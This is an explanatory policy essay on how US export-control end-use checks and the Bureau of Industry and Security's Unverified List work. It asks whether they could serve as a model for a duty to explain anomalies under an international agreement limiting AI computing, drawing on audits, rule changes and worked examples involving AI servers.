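# US export-control end-use checks and the Unverified List as a model for a duty to explain

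## What US export controls ask of a foreign buyer

US export controls are the US government's rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, who may receive them and what the recipients may do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for ordinary commerce, including trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. These goods include AI chips, the advanced chips that train and run AI models. BIS also carries out end-use checks, in which its officials, or other US officials acting for it, visit a foreign company to see whether it is genuine and uses controlled goods as declared. If BIS still can't tell after a check, it can put the company on a public list, which makes trade with the company harder even though nobody has shown that it broke a rule.

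That arrangement is unusual, and it is relevant to any international agreement to limit AI computing. Such an agreement would need a way to treat a party that cannot or will not explain something odd, and the United States already does roughly this at the national level. Judging whether the US system is a good precedent requires some knowledge of how the controls work.

### Why the rules follow the goods

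The BIS rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Introduction To Commerce Department Export Controls*, they cover most commercial items, including purely commercial ones with no obvious military use. Other agencies control more specialised trade. The State Department, for instance, controls weapons exports.

An item is "subject to the EAR" when BIS has jurisdiction over it. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, distinguishes this from needing a licence, and many items subject to the EAR can be exported without one. With some exclusions, such as published information, the phrase covers everything in the United States, including goods in transit between two foreign countries, and all US-origin items wherever they are.

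The EAR also covers many foreign-made products. A foreign product generally comes under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a handful of countries such as Cuba. For some sensitive items, any US content is enough. The rules that matter for AI chips are the foreign direct product rules, under which a chip can be subject to the EAR because the factory that made it relies on equipment derived from specified US technology. For AI chips, this applies whatever the destination. BIS rewrote much of its chip policy in November 2026 but kept that worldwide reach, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

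Suppose a US company exports AI servers to a buyer in Singapore. If the buyer sends them on to Vietnam, it makes a reexport, which BIS defines as a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. If it sells them to another buyer in Singapore, it makes a transfer (in-country), which means a change of end user or end use within the same country. A change of end use is enough on its own, so an owner that keeps the servers where they are may still need the US government's permission to use them for a new purpose.

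BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, deals with overseas data centres that rent out computing power. If a data centre acquires AI chips lawfully and later begins to supply large volumes of computing to companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, whoever makes that change needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if that person took no part in the original sale. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier documents used "AI", because of an executive order on terminology.)

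The US government cares about who ends up with a capability, and the first delivery address is weak evidence of that when the goods are portable and last for years. A control that applied only to the first buyer would mostly affect who that buyer was. The EAR therefore also cover later recipients and third parties who deal with the goods. Under BIS's *Part 736*, which sets out ten general prohibitions, nobody may sell, finance, store, transport or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it.

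A foreign buyer may own the goods outright and never have operated in the United States, but it still has obligations to the US government about what it does with them. A 2018 statute authorises the Commerce Department to conduct checks abroad, but BIS commits its officials to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. They have no general power to force open a warehouse in Singapore, for example. The US government can, however, restrict future shipments to the buyer, and much of the system's practical effect comes from that power.

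### Licence, licence exception, no licence

Under BIS's general prohibitions, a person may trade in items subject to the EAR without authorisation unless the regulations require it. Whether they do depends on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the parties are doing, such as financing a weapons project.

If a shipment needs a licence, the exporter must apply to BIS and wait for a decision. For example, the November 2026 rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that goods go to an unauthorised user, place or use. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions, but locally owned data centre companies are not.

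A licence exception is a standing permission to export goods that would otherwise need a licence. The exporter does not apply for it, but by using it certifies that the transaction meets the published conditions. BIS's *Part 740* includes an exception for shipments of limited value, which sets a dollar ceiling for each eligible category of goods. Orders below the ceiling may go to any country in a broad group. The ceiling applies to each category separately, so in BIS's example an $8,000 order can go because it contains $3,500 of goods from one category and $4,500 from another, each with a ceiling of $5,000. An exporter may not split a larger order to get under the ceiling. It also may not use any licence exception if a party to the transaction is on the Unverified List.

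Some shipments need no licence. Most products under BIS jurisdiction are not on its list of specifically controlled items and are labelled EAR99. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, describes them as generally low-technology consumer goods. A crate of kitchen appliances for a shop in São Paulo would be typical. The exporter still has to make sure that the crate is not going to an embargoed country, a prohibited user or a prohibited use, because the destination or recipient can make a licence necessary even when the goods would not.

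These categories differ in what BIS knows and when. When an exporter applies for a licence, officials see the buyer, the goods and the declared use before the goods ship, and they can order a check before deciding. When the goods ship under an exception or need no licence, the exporter usually judges the transaction alone, based on what the buyer has told it.

### What a promise about end use is worth

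Under the "know your customer" guidance in BIS's *Part 732*, an exporter that sees no warning signs may rely on its customer's statements and generally has no duty to verify them. This is reasonable, because a company with thousands of foreign customers cannot investigate each of them, and most are what they appear to be. But it means the controls depend largely on information from the buyer, who has the strongest motive to distort it.

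BIS sometimes requires the promise in writing. One licence exception, for certain technology and software, is available only if the importer first gives a written assurance, by letter or fax, that it will not pass the material on to listed countries without authorisation. An importer planning diversion can sign this as easily as an honest one, so the signature alone does little to tell them apart. Even a sincere promise can become unreliable, since the company may have a new owner and surplus hardware within a year.

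For exports with possible nuclear uses, BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) has licensing officers consider the buyer's assurances together with other evidence, including whether the goods suit the stated purpose, whether the buyer has engaged in clandestine procurement and whether earlier goods were diverted. BIS guidance also lists as a warning sign a customer that declares it will not make advanced chips but orders equipment that manufacturers use almost exclusively for making them.

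A written promise is still useful because it records what the buyer has claimed. In an end-use check, an official mainly compares that claim with what is in the buyer's warehouse. A bad result can put the buyer on one of two lists. The Unverified List names foreign parties whose bona fides, meaning their legitimacy and reliability as recipients of controlled goods, BIS has been unable to verify. The far harsher Entity List names foreign parties that US officials consider a danger to national security or foreign policy interests. They may receive some or all items subject to the EAR only under a licence, which US policy is usually to refuse.

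### A duty to explain

A duty to explain is an obligation to account for an anomaly when asked, with consequences if the account is missing or unsatisfactory. It has four parts:

1. An anomaly: some observable fact that does not fit what the party has declared, or what one would expect of a party in its position.
2. A request: somebody with the authority to ask puts the anomaly to the party and gives it a chance to answer.
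3. A standard: a way of deciding whether the answer is good enough.
4. A consequence: something the party loses if it gives no answer or a bad one.

Suppose a data centre has declared 1,000 AI chips and visiting officials count 900. The gap of 100 is the anomaly, and the officials ask where the missing chips are. The manager replies that they failed and went back to the manufacturer. Depending on the standard, the officials might accept the manager's word or insist on return receipts with matching serial numbers. If the receipts never arrive, the data centre might be unable to buy more chips until they do, even though nobody has established that the 100 chips went somewhere forbidden.

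The BIS guidance already has exporters follow much the same sequence on a small scale. It calls anomalies that should make a seller suspicious "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer declining routine installation of a machine, or a freight company being listed as the final destination. Once a red flag appears, the exporter can no longer take the buyer's word and must inquire. It then reconsiders everything it knows and asks whether the red flag can be "explained or justified". If so, the sale may proceed. If doubts remain, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. An exporter that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it knew of a violation.

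The legal duty here falls on the seller, but a buyer that cannot explain itself may lose the sale even if it has done nothing wrong.

The weak point is the standard, "explained or justified," which doesn't specify what evidence is enough. The seller, who would like to make the sale, is the first to decide whether an explanation meets it. A government inspector doesn't have that motive but may have others, and a standard this vague lets the inspector reject any answer.

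A party could try to defeat a duty to explain by keeping no records and asking its customers no questions, so that it has no answer to give. BIS guidance calls this "self-blinding" when an exporter does it. A firm that deliberately shuts out bad information is not protected by its ignorance, and enforcement officials usually treat the practice as making the offence worse. The EAR also require parties to keep records of their transactions for five years. A duty to explain probably needs similar rules on both self-blinding and record-keeping, because it is hard to penalise people fairly for lacking documents that nobody told them to keep.

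### The same problem in an agreement on AI computing

Suppose several governments agreed to limit the computing power anyone may use to train advanced AI models, and that inspectors could visit data centres. The inspectors could count chips, read electricity meters and look through customer contracts. Much of what they saw would be consistent with either compliance or a breach.

The November 2026 rule's new licence requirement for large-scale computing services to Chinese companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts a user sees. So the same chips in the same building, serving the same customer, may or may not need a licence depending on what they are calculating, and nobody can tell which by looking at the racks. Inspectors would constantly face this problem under an agreement that restricted some uses of AI chips and allowed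 others. They might find fewer chips than the records show, a building that draws more power than its declared workload needs, or a large customer with no visible business. Each of these has innocent explanations, such as failed hardware, a cooling fault or a start-up that is secretive about its product, but cheating would look the same from outside.

Can a party fairly and usefully be penalized for failing to explain itself when nobody has shown a violation? If the agreement allowed a response only after proof of a breach, a cheating party would do best to say nothing, since it would hold most of the proof. Treating every oddity as a breach would punish bad bookkeeping and legitimate commercial secrecy along with cheating, and would give governments good reason to keep inspectors out. A duty to explain avoids both problems only if an honest party can meet the standard at a cost it can bear,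 without revealing secrets unrelated to the limit, and a dishonest party would find a convincing false answer difficult or expensive to produce. Whether end-use checks and the Unverified List meet those conditions depends partly on the law and partly on how BIS has used them.

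## How an end-use check works

Officials carrying out an end-use check look at goods from a particular shipment to judge whether the company is what the International Trade Administration calls a "reliable recipient" of US goods. Checks on licensed goods aim only for "reasonable assurance" that the buyer is keeping to the licence, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

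Much of the public detail on how BIS runs the checks comes from *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General, the Commerce Department's internal watchdog. The audit covered checks from October 2021 to September 2023 that BIS had linked to Russia or Belarus, so some of its criticisms may not apply to AI chips, but it describes the general procedure.

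### Choosing whom to visit

A check begins when an export compliance specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for transactions that look risky. BIS's annual targeting strategy gives priority to sensitive goods, emerging technologies and regions of concern. For Russia, where BIS was already refusing licences for high-risk goods, the specialists mostly looked at shipments to other countries from which the goods might be sent on to Russia.

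The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also ask for a check, according to an earlier audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020).

Before any visit, the specialist asks the exporter or the freight company for documents. These might include the licence and its conditions, the purchase order, the invoice, the airway bill, and a technical description or photographs of the goods. If the documents settle the specialist's doubts about a past shipment, BIS generally doesn't visit. This is a small duty to explain, but it falls on the exporter, and the buyer may never learn of the request.

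The documents also matter during the visit, because the official uses them to check what should be there. An official who knows only that the buyer received "servers" can confirm little more than that there are servers in the building. Even so, BIS doesn't require its specialists to obtain these documents.

### Who goes, and who has to agree

Most end-use checks are done by export control officers, who are BIS officials based at US embassies and consulates. They carried out about 88 per cent of checks in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. Each officer covers a region as well as the host country, and also advises companies and deals with local governments.

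Where BIS has no officer within reach, it uses its Sentinel Program. Two special agents, who normally investigate export crimes inside the United States, fly out and visit a series of companies in one trip. One trip to Israel in November 2015 included at least 42 checks.

Commercial officers at US embassies, who work for the International Trade Administration, also do some checks. Their main job is to help American companies sell abroad. They probably know the local market better than a visiting agent, but they have less reason to be suspicious of a good customer. It is unclear whether this affects the results. In the 2020 audit, the inspector general could not even compare how quickly the two kinds of officer completed their checks, because the specialists often had not recorded the dates.

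BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the official arranges a date through the embassy and the host government. The visit depends on their cooperation. The eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) to persons listed*, the part of the EAR that governs the Unverified List, lists a host government's lack of cooperation as one reason a check may fail. Since October 2022, a prolonged refusal can also make the company more likely to be added to the Entity List.

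The company therefore usually knows that visitors are coming, and its American supplier may have coached it as well. *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, by the law firm Diaz Trade Law, lists whether anyone told the foreign customer what to expect among the factors that determine how exposed an exporter is. Preparing an honest customer is sensible, because it can use the time to find its records and make sure somebody who understands them is in the office, but a dishonest customer can use the same time to arrange the warehouse.

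### Checks before and after shipment

A pre-license check takes place while BIS is considering a license application. The goods are still in the United States, so the official cannot count them at the buyer's site, but can find out whether the company exists at its stated address, whether it does the business it claims to do, and whether it could plausibly use what it has ordered. For AI servers, the power supply can help answer that last question. A server with eight top-end chips can draw around ten kilowatts, so 250 of them need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling, which a company renting two floors of an office block is unlikely to have.

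But a well-funded front company can rent a real data centre, pass this test, and still resell all the goods the day they arrive. A pre-license check mostly catches buyers who are not set up to do what they say, and makes pretending more expensive for the rest. Its main advantage is that BIS can refuse the licence if the answers are poor, before the goods have shipped.

A post-shipment verification happens after delivery. The official can see whether the buyer still has the goods, whether it uses them as the licence and the EAR require, and whether it has passed them to somebody else. BIS can do this for both licensed goods and goods that needed no licence, whereas a pre-license check requires a licence application. If the goods are missing, BIS can investigate and restrict future sales, but it is too late to stop the original shipment.

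BIS does nearly all of its end-use checks after the goods have shipped. Of the 1,840 checks it completed in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 were pre-license checks. It processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-license check. According to GAO, BIS also screens applications against internal watch lists, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review them. But for nearly all licensed buyers, no US official visits in connection with the application before the goods leave.

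### How BIS grades the result

After the visit the official writes a trip report and recommends a grade. The specialist who selected the check is supposed to enter the result in BIS's case system within five days, and a supervisor makes the final decision. There are three grades:

- Favourable: the buyer is using the item in full compliance with the licence and the regulations.
- Unfavourable: there are signs of non-compliance, such as unauthorised use or diversion.
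- Unverified: the official could not complete the check, because the company would not cooperate, nobody could find it, the official could not get in, or it was impossible to work out what had happened to the goods.

These definitions come from the 2026 audit. The 2020 audit defined the first two grades by whether the party was a reliable recipient of US goods, which required the official to judge the company as a whole and not just its use of the item. A company might use one machine exactly as its licence requires and do something quite different with the next. Neither audit comments on the change, and BIS may not intend much by it.

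After an unfavourable grade, the specialist should open an investigative lead and put the party on an internal watch list, which BIS uses to screen licence applications more closely. The specialist should also put an unverified party on the watch list and may nominate it for the public Unverified List. The results also inform later licensing decisions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016).

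### An example: 250 AI servers

Suppose a US company exports 250 AI servers to a data-centre firm in Malaysia. The licence application said the firm would keep them at one site outside Kuala Lumpur and rent them to local businesses. Ten months later, a specialist notices that the firm is only two years old and had never imported a server before. The exporter hands over the invoice, the air waybill and a packing list with 250 serial numbers, and an export control officer arranges a visit.

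The officer finds 212 servers in racks and 20 still in their boxes. The other 18 are not there. The manager says that six are away for repair and that the firm has sold twelve.

For the servers in racks, the officer compares the serial number on each case with the packing list. This is better than counting, since it rules out most borrowed machines. It isn't conclusive, because the chips are the valuable part of an AI server, and somebody could remove them and leave the labeled case in the rack. The officer could ask the staff to open a few machines, or to run the management software that reads each chip's serial number. Either way, the officer needs a list of chip serial numbers to compare with, and an ordinary packing list may not have one.

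The 20 boxed servers are where they should be, but the firm isn't using them as declared. It may be waiting for a power connection, or it may be holding the servers for resale, and sealed boxes are easy to ship on. The officer should at least look inside some of the boxes. If five of the 20 are empty and the officer opens four at random, there is about a 28 per cent chance that all four will contain servers. Opening all 20 might take an afternoon, which is a lot for an officer with another company to visit the next day.

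Repairs are a common and reasonable explanation for missing hardware, and an outsider can test it. The manager should have a return form and a courier receipt for each machine, and the manufacturer should have a record of receiving the same serial numbers. If the manufacturer has no stake in the buyer's story, its records are much better evidence than the buyer's own spreadsheet. If the repair centre is in another country, sending the servers there was a reexport, so the officer will also ask whether the firm had permission.

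To account for the twelve servers that the firm sold, the officer asks for the sales contract, proof of payment, delivery records and the new owner's name. If the new owner is also in Malaysia, the sale was a transfer (in-country), which may have needed BIS's permission. Good records would show that the servers went to a second company, but nobody has checked that company, and BIS may have to arrange another visit to find out whether the servers are there.

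The check on the twelve servers could end in any of the three grades. If the sale was lawful and the records are good, the grade may be favourable. If the firm sold the servers to a buyer that was not allowed to have them, the grade is unfavourable. If the manager can't find the contract and doesn't remember the customer's name, the officer can't tell what happened, and the proper grade is unverified. The regulation treats a party's inability to "demonstrate the disposition" of goods as a ground for adding that party to the Unverified List.

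A manager who knows that the sale was illegal therefore does better, at least at first, by losing the paperwork than by producing it. The paperwork would lead to an investigation, while its absence leads to a grade that doesn't accuse the firm of anything. BIS can still investigate an unverified party, and a suspicious officer will presumably keep pursuing the matter. But a duty to explain works only if the consequences of saying nothing are at least as bad as those of admitting a violation, and the grades alone do not guarantee that.

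### What one visit cannot show

If the officer had instead found all 250 servers in their racks, with the right chips inside, the check would have established where they were that afternoon.

Seeing the servers during the visit would not establish where they were the day before. The firm knew the date of the visit, so if it had lent the servers to somebody within driving distance, it could have brought them back in time. Serial numbers would not reveal this, because these would be the right machines. Records that cover the whole period are more useful. Electricity bills, for example, would show whether the site had run 250 AI servers for ten months or only since last week. The officer can ask the firm for the bills, and ideally would get them from the power company, but that probably requires the host government's help.

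The visit also wouldn't establish where the servers go afterwards. BIS may come back, but at the present rate of checks, a firm that has just passed one could reasonably guess that the next is a long way off. BIS's annual report describes a March 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. The servers came from the US manufacturer Super Micro, and one of the accused was its co-founder. If servers in a scheme like that stay with the intermediary for a few weeks, inspectors who visit during that time will find them at the location listed in the paperwork.

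Remote use is even harder to check. The firm in the example rents out computing power to customers who log in remotely, and a server training a model for a company in Shenzhen looks the same as one processing invoices for a shop in Penang. The officer can ask for customer contracts, payment records and access logs, but the firm keeps all of these itself. A customer with a Malaysian name and address may also be passing the computing power on to someone else. Checking that would require investigating the customer rather than inspecting the servers.

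Visits work better for machine tools and laboratory equipment than for AI servers, because whoever has the machine is generally the one using it. One party can hold AI servers while another uses them, so a favourable grade on the hardware is weak evidence of who benefits from it.

### How many checks, and how many people to do them

BIS completed about a thousand checks a year from 2013 to 2017, while the number of licence applications it processed rose from roughly 25,000 to 34,000. It recorded 2,988 checks over fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) reports over 1,440 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. The 2025 total was 1,840 checks in 73 countries, an increase of more than a quarter in a year. The law firm Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) explains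 that Congress has amended the export-control statute to require annual reports that cover end-use checks.

The 2026 audit breaks down by grade the 676 checks that BIS had linked mainly to Russia or Belarus:

| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

About 80 per cent of the checks were favourable. Just under 6 per cent were unfavourable, meaning they found signs of a violation, and 14 per cent were unverified, meaning the checkers could not tell either way. Any system built on these checks needs a good way to handle unverified cases, because they make up most of the results that were not favourable.

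These percentages can't be applied to exports in general, because BIS picked these transactions for looking suspicious. Better targeting would raise the share of bad results even if buyers behaved no worse. The State Department's programme for checking arms exports has a similar problem. *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that under a third of the cases the programme closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable. That share isn't directly comparable with BIS's 6 per cent, because the two agencies choose their cases differently and may define "unfavourable" differently.

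Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement at BIS, said in Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Event Recap* (2022) that the United States had made 32 million exports of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, in the previous year. If the volume is still similar, 1,840 checks amount to about one for every 17,000 such exports. Most of the 32 million were presumably harmless, so this ratio exaggerates the gap, but a buyer that attracts no special attention is very unlikely to be visited.

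Staffing explains much of this. In mid-2025 BIS had twelve officers abroad, based in ten cities: Ottawa, Frankfurt, Helsinki, Istanbul, Dubai, New Delhi, Singapore, Hong Kong, Taipei and Beijing. If those twelve did 88 per cent of the 2025 checks, each did about 135, or between two and three a week, on top of travel and other duties. Singapore was the only posting in Southeast Asia, where BIS now considers the risk of AI chip diversion higher than normal in several countries. Field agents from the US fill the gaps, but they already had an average of 23 cases each, according to BIS's budget request, against 6 to 10 for comparable FBI agents. Every Sentinel trip takes two of them away from those investigations.

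In 2025 BIS asked for 18 more officers abroad. In February 2026 David Peters, the head of export enforcement, thanked Congress for extra money but said that resources were still "spread thin" (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). By July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was proposing to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65, and total enforcement positions from 299 to 669 (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). It is hard to know whether 65 is the right number. GAO found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, and the Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation that it make one.

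### What the auditors criticised

The inspector general's 2026 audit found problems at almost every step. Most of the specialists who choose transactions to check did not say that they used BIS's own targeting guidelines, and one had not heard of them. One specialist searched shipments up to twelve months old, while another went back five years. None had done a risk assessment of their region. They worked by hand through millions of shipping records and many spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to finding a needle in a haystack.

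The record-keeping was worse. For 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, the case system lacked shipping records or the evidence that officials had collected on site. When asked, specialists produced further documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors were deciding final grades without seeing photographs, emails or shipping papers that BIS sometimes had on individual computers.

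The sample included all 132 unfavourable and unverified checks but only 25 favourable ones. Even if every favourable file was incomplete, at least 86 of the 132 checks with a bad result must have had incomplete files too. BIS expects buyers to document what happened to their goods, but for most of the checks with a bad result, its own system did not hold the documents behind the decision.

Follow-up was patchy too. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead. BIS told the auditors that an unverified party should go on the internal watch list within days, but it did this promptly in only 26 of 94 cases. In 23 cases it took more than a year, and 15 parties never went on the list. Only eight of the 94 checks led to a listing on the public Unverified List. Nomination is discretionary, so some of the other decisions may have been reasonable, but specialists conceded that they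 should have nominated the parties in 19 more cases. One company had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody did. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

A party that did not explain itself satisfactorily often faced no public consequence, and whether it did depended partly on staff departures that month. This is probably the most troubling finding for anyone who wants to copy the system.

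BIS accepted four of the inspector general's six recommendations, including written procedures, training and central storage of evidence. It rejected a recommendation to study the cost of automating its targeting, saying it was already working on better tools, and the auditors did not contest this.

The auditors and BIS disagreed mainly over how many checks are enough. The auditors said that BIS checks less than 1 per cent of items exported each year, which gave no assurance that the checks were reducing the threat. They wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS replied that the comparison was unfair because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm products, pose no security risk. It also said that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush, and that the checks plainly worked because almost 20 per cent of those aimed at Russia and Belarus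 had ended as unfavourable or unverified.

BIS is right that total exports are the wrong basis for comparison, although its claim about jurisdiction seems inconsistent with its own description of the EAR as covering most commercial items. The useful comparison would be with the number of high-risk shipments, which BIS does not appear to know. The recommendation it rejected was meant to find that number. The worry about rushing is reasonable, but as the auditors noted, BIS already sets a target for the number of checks in its annual performance plan.

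The 20 per cent figure is weaker evidence than BIS suggests. It shows that specialists can find suspicious buyers, but not how many they miss. In most of the cases it counts, BIS could not establish what had happened. The inspector general concluded that BIS had no real way to measure how much the checks improve compliance.

BIS also blamed a staff shortage, and during the audit period it had only eleven export control officers and one analyst abroad. That reasonably explains the number of visits, but it explains the missing files less well. In the 2020 audit, auditors had already found specialists using different methods and entering unreliable data, and BIS had agreed to write standard procedures. When the auditors returned, they found that the resulting guides covered how to enter a check in the computer system but not how to choose one.

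## The Unverified List: a finding that something could not be verified

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first Unverified List on 14 June 2002, naming foreign parties to past exports that US officials had been unable to check. BIS told exporters that a listing created no new licence requirement and was only a red flag. An exporter with an order from a listed company had to make its own inquiries before shipping.

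This left exporters to find out whether the company was genuine, which US officials had tried and failed to do. The red flag also applied to a listed person at any address in the country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Unverified Parties*, the web page that carried the list in 2008.

### How the warning became a rule

In 2004 BIS began to include on the Unverified List parties whose existence or authenticity it could not verify, as well as those it had been unable to visit. The 2002 grounds for the list already included a lack of cooperation by the buyer. In 2008 BIS made obstructing a check, for example by refusing access or giving false information, a ground for the much harsher Entity List, so a company that turned officials away could now end up on either list.

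The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013), a rule published that December and in force from 21 January 2014, dropped a buyer's lack of cooperation as a ground for the Unverified List. The change was meant to end the overlap with the Entity List. BIS would use the Entity List for obstruction and keep the Unverified List for parties it didn't know enough about. The rule also gave exporters definite steps to follow, because members of the public had raised concerns about how to handle a red flag that came from the government.

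BIS also stopped listing companies merely because they were connected to a listed one. It said it would instead check one of the affiliate's own transactions and list the affiliate only if that check failed too.

The proposal drew one public comment, perhaps because the list then had 36 names and BIS expected the number to stay limited. BIS deleted all 36 and added the first names under the new criteria in June 2014 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014).

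The boundary between the two lists is less clear than the 2013 rule suggests. If a company never answers its email, officials may regard it as impossible to contact, a ground for the Unverified List, or as refusing to provide information, a ground for the Entity List. The company has no incentive to clarify which is true. According to the inspector general in 2026, the internal "unverified" grade used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers companies that would not cooperate. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes the reasons for incomplete checks as "including but not limited to" ones unrelated to the foreign party's cooperation. The 2013 rule had no such qualifier, so BIS seems to have left itself more room to put uncooperative parties on the Unverified List.

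### The grounds for listing

The criteria are in section 744.15(c) of the EAR. According to the eCFR, BIS may list a foreign party if it cannot verify the party's bona fides because an end-use check "cannot be completed satisfactorily for reasons outside of the ...". The section gives three examples:

1. During the check, the party is unable to show what happened to items subject to the EAR.
2. BIS cannot verify that the party exists or is authentic, for instance because nobody can locate or contact it.
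3. A lack of cooperation by the host government prevents the check from taking place.

These are examples, so other circumstances could qualify. The word "may" also means that BIS doesn't have to list anyone, which is how so many of the unverified parties in the 2026 audit stayed off the list.

The regulation does not define "reasons outside the U.S. Government's control". The phrase presumably excludes failures on the American side, such as an officer cancelling a trip because the travel budget has run out. The regulation doesn't require the foreign party to be at fault. The law firm Steptoe gives the example of an exporter that puts an old address on a licence application after its customer has moved. Officials go to the old address, find nobody, and may list the customer because of the exporter's mistake. In the host-government case, a company that had its records ready and was willing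 to let officials in may be listed because a ministry didn't answer a letter.

BIS decides for itself whether the reason it could not verify a party was outside its control. Outsiders have little information to check that decision, because each entry on the list gives only a name, an address and the date of the notice that added it. When BIS listed 33 Chinese parties in February 2022, it gave the same general reason for all of them. A supplier reading that notice could not tell a company that had lost a machine from a university whose government had blocked the visit.

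### What changes for a listed party

The restrictions apply whenever a listed party takes part in a transaction, even if it is only an intermediary that receives the goods on the way to somebody else. They depend on how the shipment would otherwise have travelled:

| Shipment | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a licence | Exporter applies for a licence | Exporter applies for a licence |
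| Qualifies for a licence exception | Ships under the exception | Exporter applies for a licence |
| Needs no licence | Ships | Ships once the listed party has signed a UVL statement |

The exporter must also file a record in the Automated Export System, the government's database of outgoing shipments, for every export of physical goods to a listed party. Normally it has to file only if the goods need a licence or are worth more than a certain amount, and most shipments to Canada are exempt. Neither the minimum value nor the Canada exemption applies to a listed party. Software and technology sent electronically don't require this filing but still need the signed statement.

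Under the 2013 rule a listed party's involvement also remains a red flag, so the exporter still has to make inquiries.

Section 744.15 mainly gives BIS information. A controlled item that would have shipped to a listed party under a licence exception now needs a licence application, so officials can look at the buyer first. A cheap item that would have gone unrecorded now appears in a database. The section does not ban exports to listed parties or tell officials to refuse licences for them.

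### The UVL statement

A UVL statement is a signed document that the listed party gives to its supplier. The supplier keeps it on file and doesn't need BIS's approval before shipping. It has six clauses:

1. The party gives its name, its complete physical address, its telephone and fax numbers, its email address and any website, and the name and title of the person signing. If its shipping, corporate and end-user addresses differ, it must give all of them. A post office box is not enough.
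2. It agrees not to put the items to any use that the EAR prohibit, and not to pass them to any prohibited destination, use or user.
3. It declares the end use, the end user and the country of ultimate destination.
4. It agrees to cooperate with end-use checks on any item subject to the EAR in transactions to which it was a party in the last five years. This includes helping the check to happen on time and giving full and accurate information about where the items went.
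5. It agrees to provide copies of the statement and of the other records that the EAR require.
6. It certifies that the person signing has the authority to bind it.

Clauses 2 and 3 are promises about end use, and they may offer even less assurance than usual because the US government has already failed to confirm the signatory's word. BIS argued that the statement at least establishes that the party knows the rules, and helps with enforcement if the party breaks them.

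Clause 4 goes further and requires a listed party that wants even one small order to open five years of purchases to inspection, including, in most cases, the purchase that put it on the list. BIS said in 2013 that it wanted to settle its earlier concerns along with any about the current sale. The clause therefore uses the party's wish to keep buying to restart the check that failed. This works only if the party still wants American goods and can make the check possible. A company whose government blocks inspections can sign clause 4 in good faith and be unable to honour it.

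BIS had also asked for consent to pre-license checks in its proposal, but it dropped this from the final version because the statement covers only goods that need no license.

### One shipment before and after

Suppose a firm in Ohio sells replacement cooling fans to a contractor in Penang, Malaysia. The fans need no licence, and the contractor orders a $900 box every three months.

Before the contractor is listed, the Ohio firm checks the contractor's name against the government's screening lists, sees no warning signs and ships without applying for a license. The $900 order is also small enough that the firm files no export record, so BIS may never learn that the contractor exists.

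BIS then tries to check an older shipment, finds an empty unit at the address on the invoice and adds the contractor to the Unverified List. A box already on its way can probably continue. In February 2022, for example, BIS let goods on the dock or in transit travel under the old terms if they completed the journey by 10 March.

The firm's screening software blocks the next order, and somebody has to find out what the Unverified List is. The firm asks the contractor for an explanation and learns that the contractor moved two years ago and the invoice had the old address. The firm sends the UVL statement, and a director in Penang signs it. The firm then files an export record, ships the fans and keeps the statement. It can reuse the statement for the following quarter's box if the parties and the product are the same, but it must keep a log that links each shipment to the statement. If the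 contractor orders pumps instead, it must sign a new statement.

The fans arrive, perhaps two weeks late, and the firm spends a few extra hours of staff time on the order. That would be trivial on an order of $900,000, but if the firm makes $150 on each box, it may well decide this customer isn't worth keeping. Steptoe makes the same point about high-volume, low-margin trade, where having to document every shipment can be a serious deterrent.

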